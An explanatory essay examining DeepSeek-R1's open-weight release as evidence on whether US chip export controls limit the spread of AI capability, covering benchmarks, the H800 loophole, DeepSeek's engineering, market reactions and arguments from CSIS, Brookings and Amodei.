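# DeepSeek-R1's open release as a test of how AI capability spreads under export controls

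## What DeepSeek released and which controls it worked under

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps to work through a problem before answering. On tests of mathematics and programming it scored about as well as o1, then the leading reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, alter it and build products on it.

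By that date the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years. Under supplier controls like these, the states that make a scarce input decide who may buy it. The rationale is that training a strong model takes thousands of chips and very few companies can make them, so whoever governs their sale has a say in who gets strong models. The controls were supposed to hold back companies like DeepSeek, but DeepSeek built R1 and then released it for anyone to use. Within a week its app topped the free chart of Apple's US App Store, US technology shares sold off, and people were already arguing over whether the controls had failed.

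### The company

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes much of what followed to this parentage. High-speed trading firms run their own data centres and employ engineers solely to make computers respond slightly faster. By mid-2022, before any of the rules described below, High-Flyer also held more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a stock that only four other Chinese companies could match.

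DeepSeek had published capable models before R1, including V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December 2024, though few people outside the field had followed them. It built R1, released in January 2025, on V3.

### What DeepSeek published

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers need the chips and the money for training, which adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it on new material, and the developer can neither monitor this nor recall the copy. According to DeepSeek's model card (the technical description that accompanies a model), R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one piece of text.

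Publishing a model's weights for download is called an open-weight release. The usual commercial alternative is hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's machines and customers send it text over the internet. A host can log what customers ask, filter the answers, refuse a request or close an account. OpenAI offered o1 only through hosted access. On the day DeepSeek released R1's weights, it also opened a chat website and a paid interface for programmers, priced at $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one).

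The download included R1-Zero, an experimental model that shows most plainly what "reasoning" means here. DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarded it for correct answers in a set format, without first showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the technical paper released with the models, reports that answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and that the model went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix these problems in R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start and further rounds of training afterwards.

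A model that writes several thousand tokens before it replies needs more chip time for each user than one that replies at once. Reasoning models therefore increased the need for serving compute, the chips that run a finished model for its users. This need is separate from the chips required to train the model.

The remaining six models were small, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's ability. It started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which were already published, and trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The version with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model that does not produce the long chain of steps. The version with 32 billion scored 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini,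 OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero under the MIT licence, a permissive licence common in open software. Its release notice (DeepSeek, 2025) invited readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and said customers could now use the outputs of its paid interface to train other models. The MIT licence was a change of policy. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* noted that DeepSeek had issued the weights of V2 and V3 under its own licence but referred only to MIT for R1. The licensing of the small models is slightly different because they are based on other companies' models, with Qwen released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Llama under Meta's own terms.

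DeepSeek overstated the release's openness by calling it "fully open-source". The OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a catalogue of how open AI models are, notes that DeepSeek did not document the base model's training text, beyond a claimed 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English, or the data for the later stages. The entry also notes that DeepSeek's repository contains no training code. An outsider could run R1, change it and read how DeepSeek had made it, but could not repeat the training from the released files. The missing parts matter little for the spread of a finished capability, though they matter a good deal to anyone who wants to check how DeepSeek achieved it.

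### How close R1 came to o1

Here, "near-frontier" means close to the best publicly available models at the time of release. The claim that R1 was near-frontier rests mainly on the technical paper's comparison of it with o1-1217, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 model. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except for Codeforces, which rates programmers and programs on a scale like the one used in chess.

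| Test | Subject | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
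| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1 and OpenAI's o1 are level in mathematics; R1's lead on MATH-500 is four or five problems out of 500. OpenAI's model is better at science, editing code and answering factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of plain factual questions, o1 got 47.0% right and R1 got 30.1%. DeepSeek's claim that R1 is "on par with o1" is therefore fair for problems with a definite answer that a long calculation can reach, but too generous for the model as a whole.

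DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI's interface was hard to reach from mainland China. The two models' scores therefore come from laboratories with different testing practices. DeepSeek also removed passages that matched test questions from its training data, but acknowledged in a later version of the paper that its method could not catch paraphrases, so scores on tests older than 2024 may be somewhat too high. A more independent check came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, with an adjustment for length and formatting, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model. This result is enough to show that a Chinese company had published the weights of one of the best models then available.

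Newer American and Chinese models have long since overtaken R1 and o1. The comparison matters because it shows the gap between the two models in January 2025, when the chip rules had been in force for 27 months.

### The chip rules up to January 2025

In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which goods exporters may ship abroad only with a licence. It issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, giving as its reasons China's military modernisation, its weapons design and its surveillance of its own citizens. The limit on chips, which took effect on 21 October, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) as a test with two parts. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if both of these held:

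- links to other chips, added up in both directions, of 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The processing score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS also counted the links between chips because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow links leave fast processors idle. BIS announced a presumption of denial for most applications to ship such chips to China.

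Under this test, a chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so a chip with full processing power and links just under 600 gigabytes per second needed none. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, quickly took advantage of this. Its A100 had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the company began selling a version for China, the A800, with links of 400, as AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported. Nvidia then adapted the newer and much stronger H100 in the same way to make the H800, slowing the links but leaving intact the processing power that AI training uses. DeepSeek reports that it trained R1 on the H800.

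Government sources told CSIS that Nvidia's A800 and H800 had caught officials by surprise. Officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one limit while exceeding the other. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off a faulty part after manufacture and still sell the chip. Nvidia turned finished A100s into A800s by blowing some of these fuses. The H800 also required minor re-engineering, but far less work than a new design.

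Former government officials told CSIS that the government understood by December 2022 that the rule would not do what it wanted. It changed the rule ten months later. In the meantime, Chinese companies legally bought many A800s and H800s. Nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how many. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, but that includes chips of little use for AI. CSIS also cites reporting by The Information that there was little large-scale smuggling of the unrestricted versions during this period because the legal ones were good enough.

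The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the correction in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. It removed link speed from the test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. A score of 1,600 was enough if the chip's performance density was at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. Officials said the new density threshold would capture the A800 and the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. The agency's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might reach China, and to companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent. In the same document, the agency defended not giving industry six months' notice in 2022, saying that buyers in China would have used the time to stockpile. By the time of the correction, the A800 and H800 had given those buyers about twelve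 months to stockpile.

Nvidia answered with a third chip for the Chinese market, the H20, whose processing power was low enough to meet the new limits. The chip was still legal to sell there when R1 came out.

On 2 December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to export high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This memory sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies AI chips with data. BIS also added many Chinese firms to the government's list of restricted buyers and tightened the controls on chipmaking machines. It aimed these measures more at China's effort to produce its own AI chips than at its imports of finished ones.

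The last rule before R1 was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS published on 13 January 2025, one week before the release. Until then the chip controls had covered China and a list of other countries. The Framework required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and approved data centres, according to a law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. It capped most other countries at a total processing score of 790 million each for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. It was also the first of these rules to cover model weights, though only those of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), but they never had to because BIS announced that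 it would rescind the Framework. BIS also told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The dates limit what we can conclude from R1. DeepSeek had finished or nearly finished training it before the memory rule could have had any effect, and well before anyone had to comply with the Framework. The controls that affected R1 were the October 2022 rules, which left the gap, and the October 2023 rules, which closed it for new purchases but didn't cover chips already in Chinese data centres.

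### Five ways for capability to spread

Chips are only one of the channels through which AI capability spreads to new holders. R1 involves five such channels, and the US rules of January 2025 treated them very unequally.

- Chips. A company that can buy enough of them can train a model of its own and serve it to users. All four rules worked on this channel, and the Framework would have extended the licence requirement to nearly the whole world.
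- Model outputs. Answers from a strong model are good training material for a weaker one. None of the rules covered them. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' answers in this way, and whether DeepSeek did so is in dispute; DeepSeek's own terms for R1 allow it.
- Published methods. A technical paper spares its readers many failed experiments. The rules restricted know-how for designing and making advanced chips, but a laboratory could still describe to the world how it had trained a model.
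- Published weights. A download hands over the finished model. The Framework's control on weights stopped at closed models and left published ones free.
- Hosted access. A user anywhere with an internet connection can put a model to work without owning either chips or weights. The rules left it to the provider to decide whom to serve. OpenAI's interface was hard to reach from mainland China, but none of the four rules had made it so.

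An experiment DeepSeek ran for the paper shows how much capability can pass through a model's outputs alone. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights in two ways. In one run, the model learned by trial and error, as R1-Zero had, for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME. In the other, it learned from R1's examples and reached 72.6%. The second method took less compute and produced a much better model, but it required R1 to exist first.

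Of the channels through which AI capability spreads, only chips faced a real barrier in January 2025. That barrier could still partly limit the other channels, because running a model the size of R1 for many users also takes advanced chips. The extent depends on the compute needed to serve the model, and the controls may constrain serving and training to different degrees.

The release therefore raises two questions about supplier controls: who can train a near-frontier model when chipmakers refuse to sell, and who can use such a model once its weights are published.

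## The case that R1 showed chip controls failing

The most direct reading of R1 is that the United States tried to keep Chinese companies from training models this good and failed. People who hold this view often go further and claim that the chip shortage sped up Chinese engineers by pushing them towards efficiency, and that American firms gave up sales in China without gaining a lead in return. Neither of these further claims follows from the controls' failure to stop R1.

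### A near-frontier model despite the rules

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, appeared nine days after the release. It said the controls were already weakened by a busy black market in restricted chips and by Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad. It also described a more basic weakness, which is that engineers who are short of chips find ways to need fewer.

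The American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership* argues more generally that a strong model takes research, talent and data as well as computing power, so developers can compensate with the other three if a rule restricts only computing power. Even CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a short companion to its longer report, calls R1's arrival "contrary to what export controls promised". It adds that three other Chinese laboratories announced models at about the same time and claimed those models could match o1, which makes it harder to dismiss DeepSeek as an exception.

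The American Action Forum is less reliable on the details. It states that DeepSeek did without export-controlled chips, but the October 2023 rules had put the H800 under export control. It also states that DeepSeek used the Qwen and Llama models to give R1 its reasoning ability, when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama. If DeepSeek's account of its chips is right, it built R1 using hardware that Washington wanted to withhold but that exporters had earlier been free to sell to China for a year.

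CSIS centres its defence of chip controls on the flawed rule of October 2022, which it says largely explains DeepSeek's success. That is a better defence of the idea of chip controls than of the policy, which includes the rule's drafting and slow correction.

The 2022 rule also rested on a technical assumption that DeepSeek proved wrong. Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, observed a week after R1's release that everyone had expected leading models to need fast links between chips. But DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 chips with links at less than half the normal speed.

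### How slow links reward frugal designs

The claim that scarcity helped rests on an economic argument and an engineering one. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the economic argument in *DeepSeek's disruption of the AI industry is about market, not great-power, competition*, starting with the American companies. She notes that many AI companies spend more than 80% of the money they raise on computing. Nvidia, which has about 90% of the market for AI processors, also invests in the developers that buy them. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and hold stakes in developers too. All three earn more when models need more computing, so they had little reason to push for efficiency.

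Chinese developers could not buy the best chips. DeepSeek's cheap V2 model started a price war among them in May 2024, and Alibaba, ByteDance and several start-ups also produced capable models at low cost. Zhang concludes that the controls had the opposite of their intended effect.

DeepSeek's own account of the engineering, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that the H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The slower links matter a good deal for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them: 8 out of 256 in a given layer, plus one that every token uses. This design reduces calculation but adds communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers,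 so tokens had to travel to the chips that held their experts and back again. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication took about as long as calculation, so without further engineering the chips would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

- It limited how far tokens travel. Data moves about four times faster inside a server than between servers. A token whose eight experts sit in eight different servers has to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek allowed each token to use at most four servers, sent one copy to each, and let the faster internal links distribute it from there. This halves the worst case.
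- It scheduled the work so that one batch of data travels while the chips calculate on another, which hides nearly all of the waiting.
- It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and wrote some of the instructions in a low-level language close to the hardware.
- It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the volume on that leg.
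- It avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common technique splits the arithmetic of a single layer across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results all the time.

Thompson's claim that all of DeepSeek's design decisions make sense only for a company confined to the H800 is too strong. Zhao and colleagues do attribute the decision against tensor parallelism to the chip's reduced links, so the export rule clearly influenced that choice. The four-server limit, however, saves traffic between servers, and Nvidia did not slow those links for China. A company with H100s has the same bottleneck and could use the same method.

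The largest saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its weights for every token. The design saves computation on any chip, and OpenAI, which had no shortage of the best chips, probably used a similar one for GPT-4, released in 2023. A general shortage of computing power may still have made DeepSeek more eager to use the design, but the slow links between its chips did not.

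### The replies from CSIS

CSIS grants that Chinese firms put particular effort into techniques that suit the H800, but it denies that the controls therefore help them, partly because every laboratory was already pursuing efficiency. Any laboratory benefits from cheaper models, and High-Flyer was tuning its computers for speed before the controls existed. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, cites small American models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as products of the same effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that DeepSeek's savings fit an existing trend of falling costs.

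CSIS also reports that American companies had independently found some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret. This complicates Zhang's argument, because companies that seemed uninterested in efficiency may just have been secretive about it. But the chip controls may still have affected the direction of research. CSIS concedes that High-Flyer had worked mainly on latency, the delay before a computer responds, which is a different problem from training a large model on few chips. Some of DeepSeek's techniques were also new.

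CSIS also argues that critics should compare Chinese AI with where it would have been if China could have bought as many chips as it wanted. At the time, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a single cluster of 200,000 H100s. Before the controls, Chinese firms spent nearly as much on data centres as American firms did, and CSIS thinks it entirely possible that China would be ahead without them.

Nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have developed AI without export controls. The Diplomat (2025) suggested that they might simply have copied the heavy spending of their American counterparts and never looked for another route. That may be right, but DeepSeek's own engineers give a strong hint that they would have built a larger cluster if they had had more chips. They designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips in principle, and Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory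 constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand. RAND adds that a shortage of computing also limits experiments, including those that lead to more efficient methods. Thompson, who holds that the chip ban led directly to DeepSeek's innovations, agrees that the company would do better still with more computing.

So there is little evidence that the controls made DeepSeek faster on balance. But they probably steered some research towards methods that need less computing, and those methods will still be usable when the chips improve. Thompson expects them to carry over to AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Brookings warned that China would have both efficient methods and plenty of computing once it could make its own advanced chips.

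The remaining reply is that the controls helped American laboratories directly, even if they made DeepSeek no weaker. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it did not sell to a Chinese customer went to another buyer, usually an American one. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, has described a dinner at which he and Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. The argument is sound as long as the shortage lasts and the withheld chips suit other buyers, but it does not address what Chinese companies learn to do without those chips.

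### What investors inferred

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, taking $593 billion off its value. This was the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025), a Reuters report in Gulf Today. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's low costs more than its test scores. If a company could train and serve a model like R1 for a small fraction of the usual cost, the world would need fewer AI chips than investors had assumed when valuing Nvidia.

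A later release offers a useful comparison. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which was also near the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek had charged $2.19 per million tokens of output for R1 when OpenAI was asking $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for K3, about half the price of a leading OpenAI model. The economist Marco Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, set the price changes around the two releases side by side:

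| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | no price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | no price | −35.1% |

The broad indices moved almost identically after R1 and K3, but the heaviest losses after R1 were among companies that supply computing, while those after K3 were among rival Chinese laboratories. Taboga reads the January fall as a response to news about how much computing AI needs, and the July fall as a response to one more competitor at the usual price.

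Taboga warns that these figures are "not estimates of causal effects". Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the choice of dates is somewhat arbitrary. The July period also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The timing in January was odd too, because R1 had been out for a week and the training cost that alarmed investors had been public since DeepSeek released V3 in December.

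Demand for chips did not drop as feared. CSIS reports that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose soon after the release, as customers began to use DeepSeek's models, and that the four largest American buyers of data-centre equipment planned to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, a record year. Taboga gives Nvidia's revenue as $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When each use of a resource takes less of it, people may find so many more uses that total consumption rises.

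Zhang had counted the sell-off among the signs of DeepSeek's challenge to American companies, and Thompson had suggested that the crash might be the chip ban's main outcome. If R1 had made advanced chips less important, the governments that control their sale would have lost much of their power over AI. But Nvidia's customers spent the next eighteen months bidding for more of these chips.

### Sales lost in China

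Strong demand elsewhere also affects how much the controls cost American firms. Brookings argued in January 2025 that broad controls take customers from these firms and do little for American leadership. The American Action Forum said that chip companies do less research when they have less revenue, and that more paperwork drives buyers to Chinese suppliers in the 150 or so countries that the Framework for AI Diffusion placed in its middle tier. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

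Some of the losses were real even during the shortage. After R1, the Commerce Department also restricted the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). A charge of that size suggests that, contrary to the CSIS argument, Nvidia could not simply sell chips made for China to other customers.

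The predicted damage to Nvidia as a whole has not occurred. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of AI chips to China in its latest quarter. In November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them there, although it had American licences to do so. Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026) reported that total revenue for that quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's revenue has doubled while China buys so little, so the company is not short of money for research.

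The more lasting worry is that the controls strengthen China's own suppliers. The later Brookings commentary argues that a shortage of American chips enlarges Huawei's market and so increases the incentive to invest. Huawei's phones and other devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which could help it sell AI data centres there. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, the engineering professor Rakesh Kumar (2025) also argues that the controls drove China to build its own AI hardware.

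Brookings's remedy is to let Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell China chips that are good but not the best, so that Chinese firms have less reason to develop their own. This is in tension with its warning about the same companies having both efficient methods and ample computing power. DeepSeek has already published its methods, and American chips would give Chinese companies the computing power sooner than Huawei could.

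## The case that R1 showed chip controls working slowly

DeepSeek reported training on chips that exporters could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Supporters of the controls therefore argued that R1 could not show what the tighter rules would do. They expected the effect to appear later, once Chinese companies needed far more chips than they had stockpiled.

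Amodei makes the most detailed version of this case in his late January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with DeepSeek's, so his company gains if Chinese rivals cannot get advanced chips. Part of his argument rests on the training cost of an Anthropic model, which he gives only roughly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues along similar lines in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), as does Gregory Allen in his long CSIS report of 7 March 2025.

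### Amodei's arithmetic

Many people were comparing the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 with the billions that American AI companies spend. Amodei objected that the $6 million paid for one training run and left out the research behind it. As a fairer comparison he offered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said cost "a few $10M's" to train. He then worked out how much cheaper V3 should have been if nothing unusual had happened:

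- The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. This is his guess. A paper from his team in 2020 had put the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68 times a year, and he thinks that the pace has since risen and that better hardware adds to it.
- V3 was weaker than the leading American models of a year earlier, by a factor of about two. In other words, their developers could have reached V3's level for half the money.
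- Four times two is eight, so V3 could cost an eighth as much as those models and still be on trend.

An eightfold drop in cost is at the high end of what Amodei's own figures support. He puts the American models at seven to ten months older than V3, so at fourfold a year, costs would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling that for V3's lower ability gives 4.5 to 6.3. Whether DeepSeek did better than this depends on what Sonnet cost. V3 was about five times cheaper and on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, but nine times cheaper and clearly ahead if it cost $50 million. Amodei's conclusion that DeepSeek was on trend "at best" is therefore stronger than his published figures allow. But his main point holds, because none of these figures comes near the savings of a hundredfold or more that people were talking about. The trend also has support from outside Anthropic. CSIS cites an estimate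 by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and model designs alone bring a threefold gain each year.

If V3 was roughly on trend, the chip shortage neither produced the exceptional efficiency gains that Zhang's argument would suggest nor visibly held DeepSeek's efficiency back. The arithmetic helps rebut the claim that the controls failed, but it is not evidence that they worked.

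Amodei's argument also depends on the claim that falling costs do not reduce the need for chips. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers put more computing power into training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that halves the cost lets a company reach 40% for $5 million, but in practice companies keep spending the $10 million and get a better model.

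Two policy researchers, Heim and Huang, distinguish between the "access effect" of cheaper methods, which lets a small developer reach a level that others have already reached, and the "performance effect", which lets a developer with a large cluster go further than anyone has gone. Chip controls can do little about the access effect. The case for them depends on the performance effect, and therefore on the best models continuing to need more chips than China can get.

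### The crossover point

R1 matched o1 on many tests within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, too soon for a slow fall in costs to explain. Amodei's explanation is that reasoning models were new. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which is the expensive stage, and then use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced R1-Zero. In January 2025 every company was still spending little on this second stage, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A company with far less money than OpenAI could therefore get similar results if it already had a strong model to start from, as DeepSeek did with V3.

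Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly. Companies were already working to raise second-stage spending to hundreds of millions of dollars, then billions, and at that scale the number of chips would matter again. A crossover point would also explain why three other Chinese laboratories claimed to match o1 at about the same time.

Amodei's argument has two weak points. He assumes that followers have to pay for the later gains themselves, although DeepSeek's small models had just shown how much a developer can gain by training on a stronger model's answers. (He says in a footnote that he takes no position on whether DeepSeek did this with American models.) He also says that methods change "every once in a while". If so, each change could give companies with fewer chips another cheap chance to catch up.

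### Chips from before the rules tightened

A simpler argument is that the controls take time to work. The Foundation for American Innovation dates the full controls to October 2023 and notes that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. In January 2025 Nvidia had only recently begun to ship Blackwell, the successor to the generation that includes the H100 and H800. The legal threshold stays fixed while chips improve, so each new generation widens the gap between the chips American companies can buy and those exporters may send to China. Chinese companies can compensate for a while with clever engineering or by accepting higher running costs, but eventually they have to replace their older chips.

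Heim and Huang also point to a difference in scale. Chinese companies were running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test of the controls to come when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading, especially if the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train.

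According to RAND, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computational performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's, if the Commerce Department had closed the gap sooner. DeepSeek says V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. At RAND's ratio, the same number of H20s would have needed more than a year, and finishing in 57 days would have taken nearly 14,000 of them. These estimates are rough, since calculation speed isn't the only thing that limits training. But CSIS cites a report that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, so a company with enough money could probably have bought 14,000. Even a well-drafted rule would have made V3 more expensive and perhaps delayed it, without preventing it.

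Supporters also expected the controls to constrain serving users more than training. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their computing on running models. Much of that is for customers, but developers also use it to generate training data for the next model. A determined company can gather enough chips for one training run, but a country's companies together will struggle to find enough to serve hundreds of millions of users.

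That is plausible, but in January 2025 the rules were weakest on compute for serving models. Nvidia's H20 was poor for training but good for serving, and the company could still sell it to China. Amodei, Heim and Huang, and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted the government to restrict it. Until that happened, a Chinese company short of serving compute could legally buy more.

### Liang's statements

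Supporters most often quoted DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*, the interviewer asked about plans to raise money. Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Liang was in a position to know, and he had little apparent reason to exaggerate the success of American policy. However, he said this before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, so the shortage he described didn't prevent either. His remark is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which says that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American companies. They can both be right if Liang was thinking of the larger models he wanted to build next. Money may also have become more of a concern since then. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*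 (Feng, 2026) reports that Liang met potential investors in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

A second statement is much weaker evidence than supporters took it to be. CSIS reports Liang as saying that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results, and attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang instead estimates that the best Chinese developers were behind by a factor of two in model design and training technique, and by another factor of two in how much they got out of their data, for a combined factor of four. This gap in know-how would have remained even if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted. It would make a chip shortage worse, but it doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

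### The halt to new sign-ups

On 27 January 2025, as its app reached the top of the App Store, DeepSeek limited new registrations. CSIS takes this as a sign that the company lacked the chips to serve so many people. DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. CSIS's explanation seems likelier given what happened next, though DeepSeek could easily have faced both an attack and a shortage.

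DeepSeek was short of the compute it needed to serve its models. In early February it stopped customers of its paid interface from adding credit to their accounts. This time it cited "server resource constraints", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that capacity would stay tight during the daytime even after it ended.

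Whether export controls caused the shortage is less clear. Any company whose audience grows that fast may run out of machines, and CSIS itself reports that OpenAI had to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model for lack of chips. DeepSeek's own figures also suggest that it served its models with a modest number of chips. Over 24 hours at the end of February, it ran V3 and R1 for users on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or about 1,800 chips, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. That is fewer than it had used to train V3. Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 chips of that generation. If it had close to that many, the shortage came partly from how DeepSeek divided its chips between research and customers.

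### What would count against the view

Evidence in January 2025 that V3 had cost a hundredth of what the trend implied would have weakened the supporters' case, because it would have meant that chips mattered much less than they thought. Evidence that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Chinese chips would also have weakened it. Amodei himself adds another possibility, arguing that if the controls were not working, DeepSeek would probably have had a full fleet of H100s instead of a mixture that included weaker chips.

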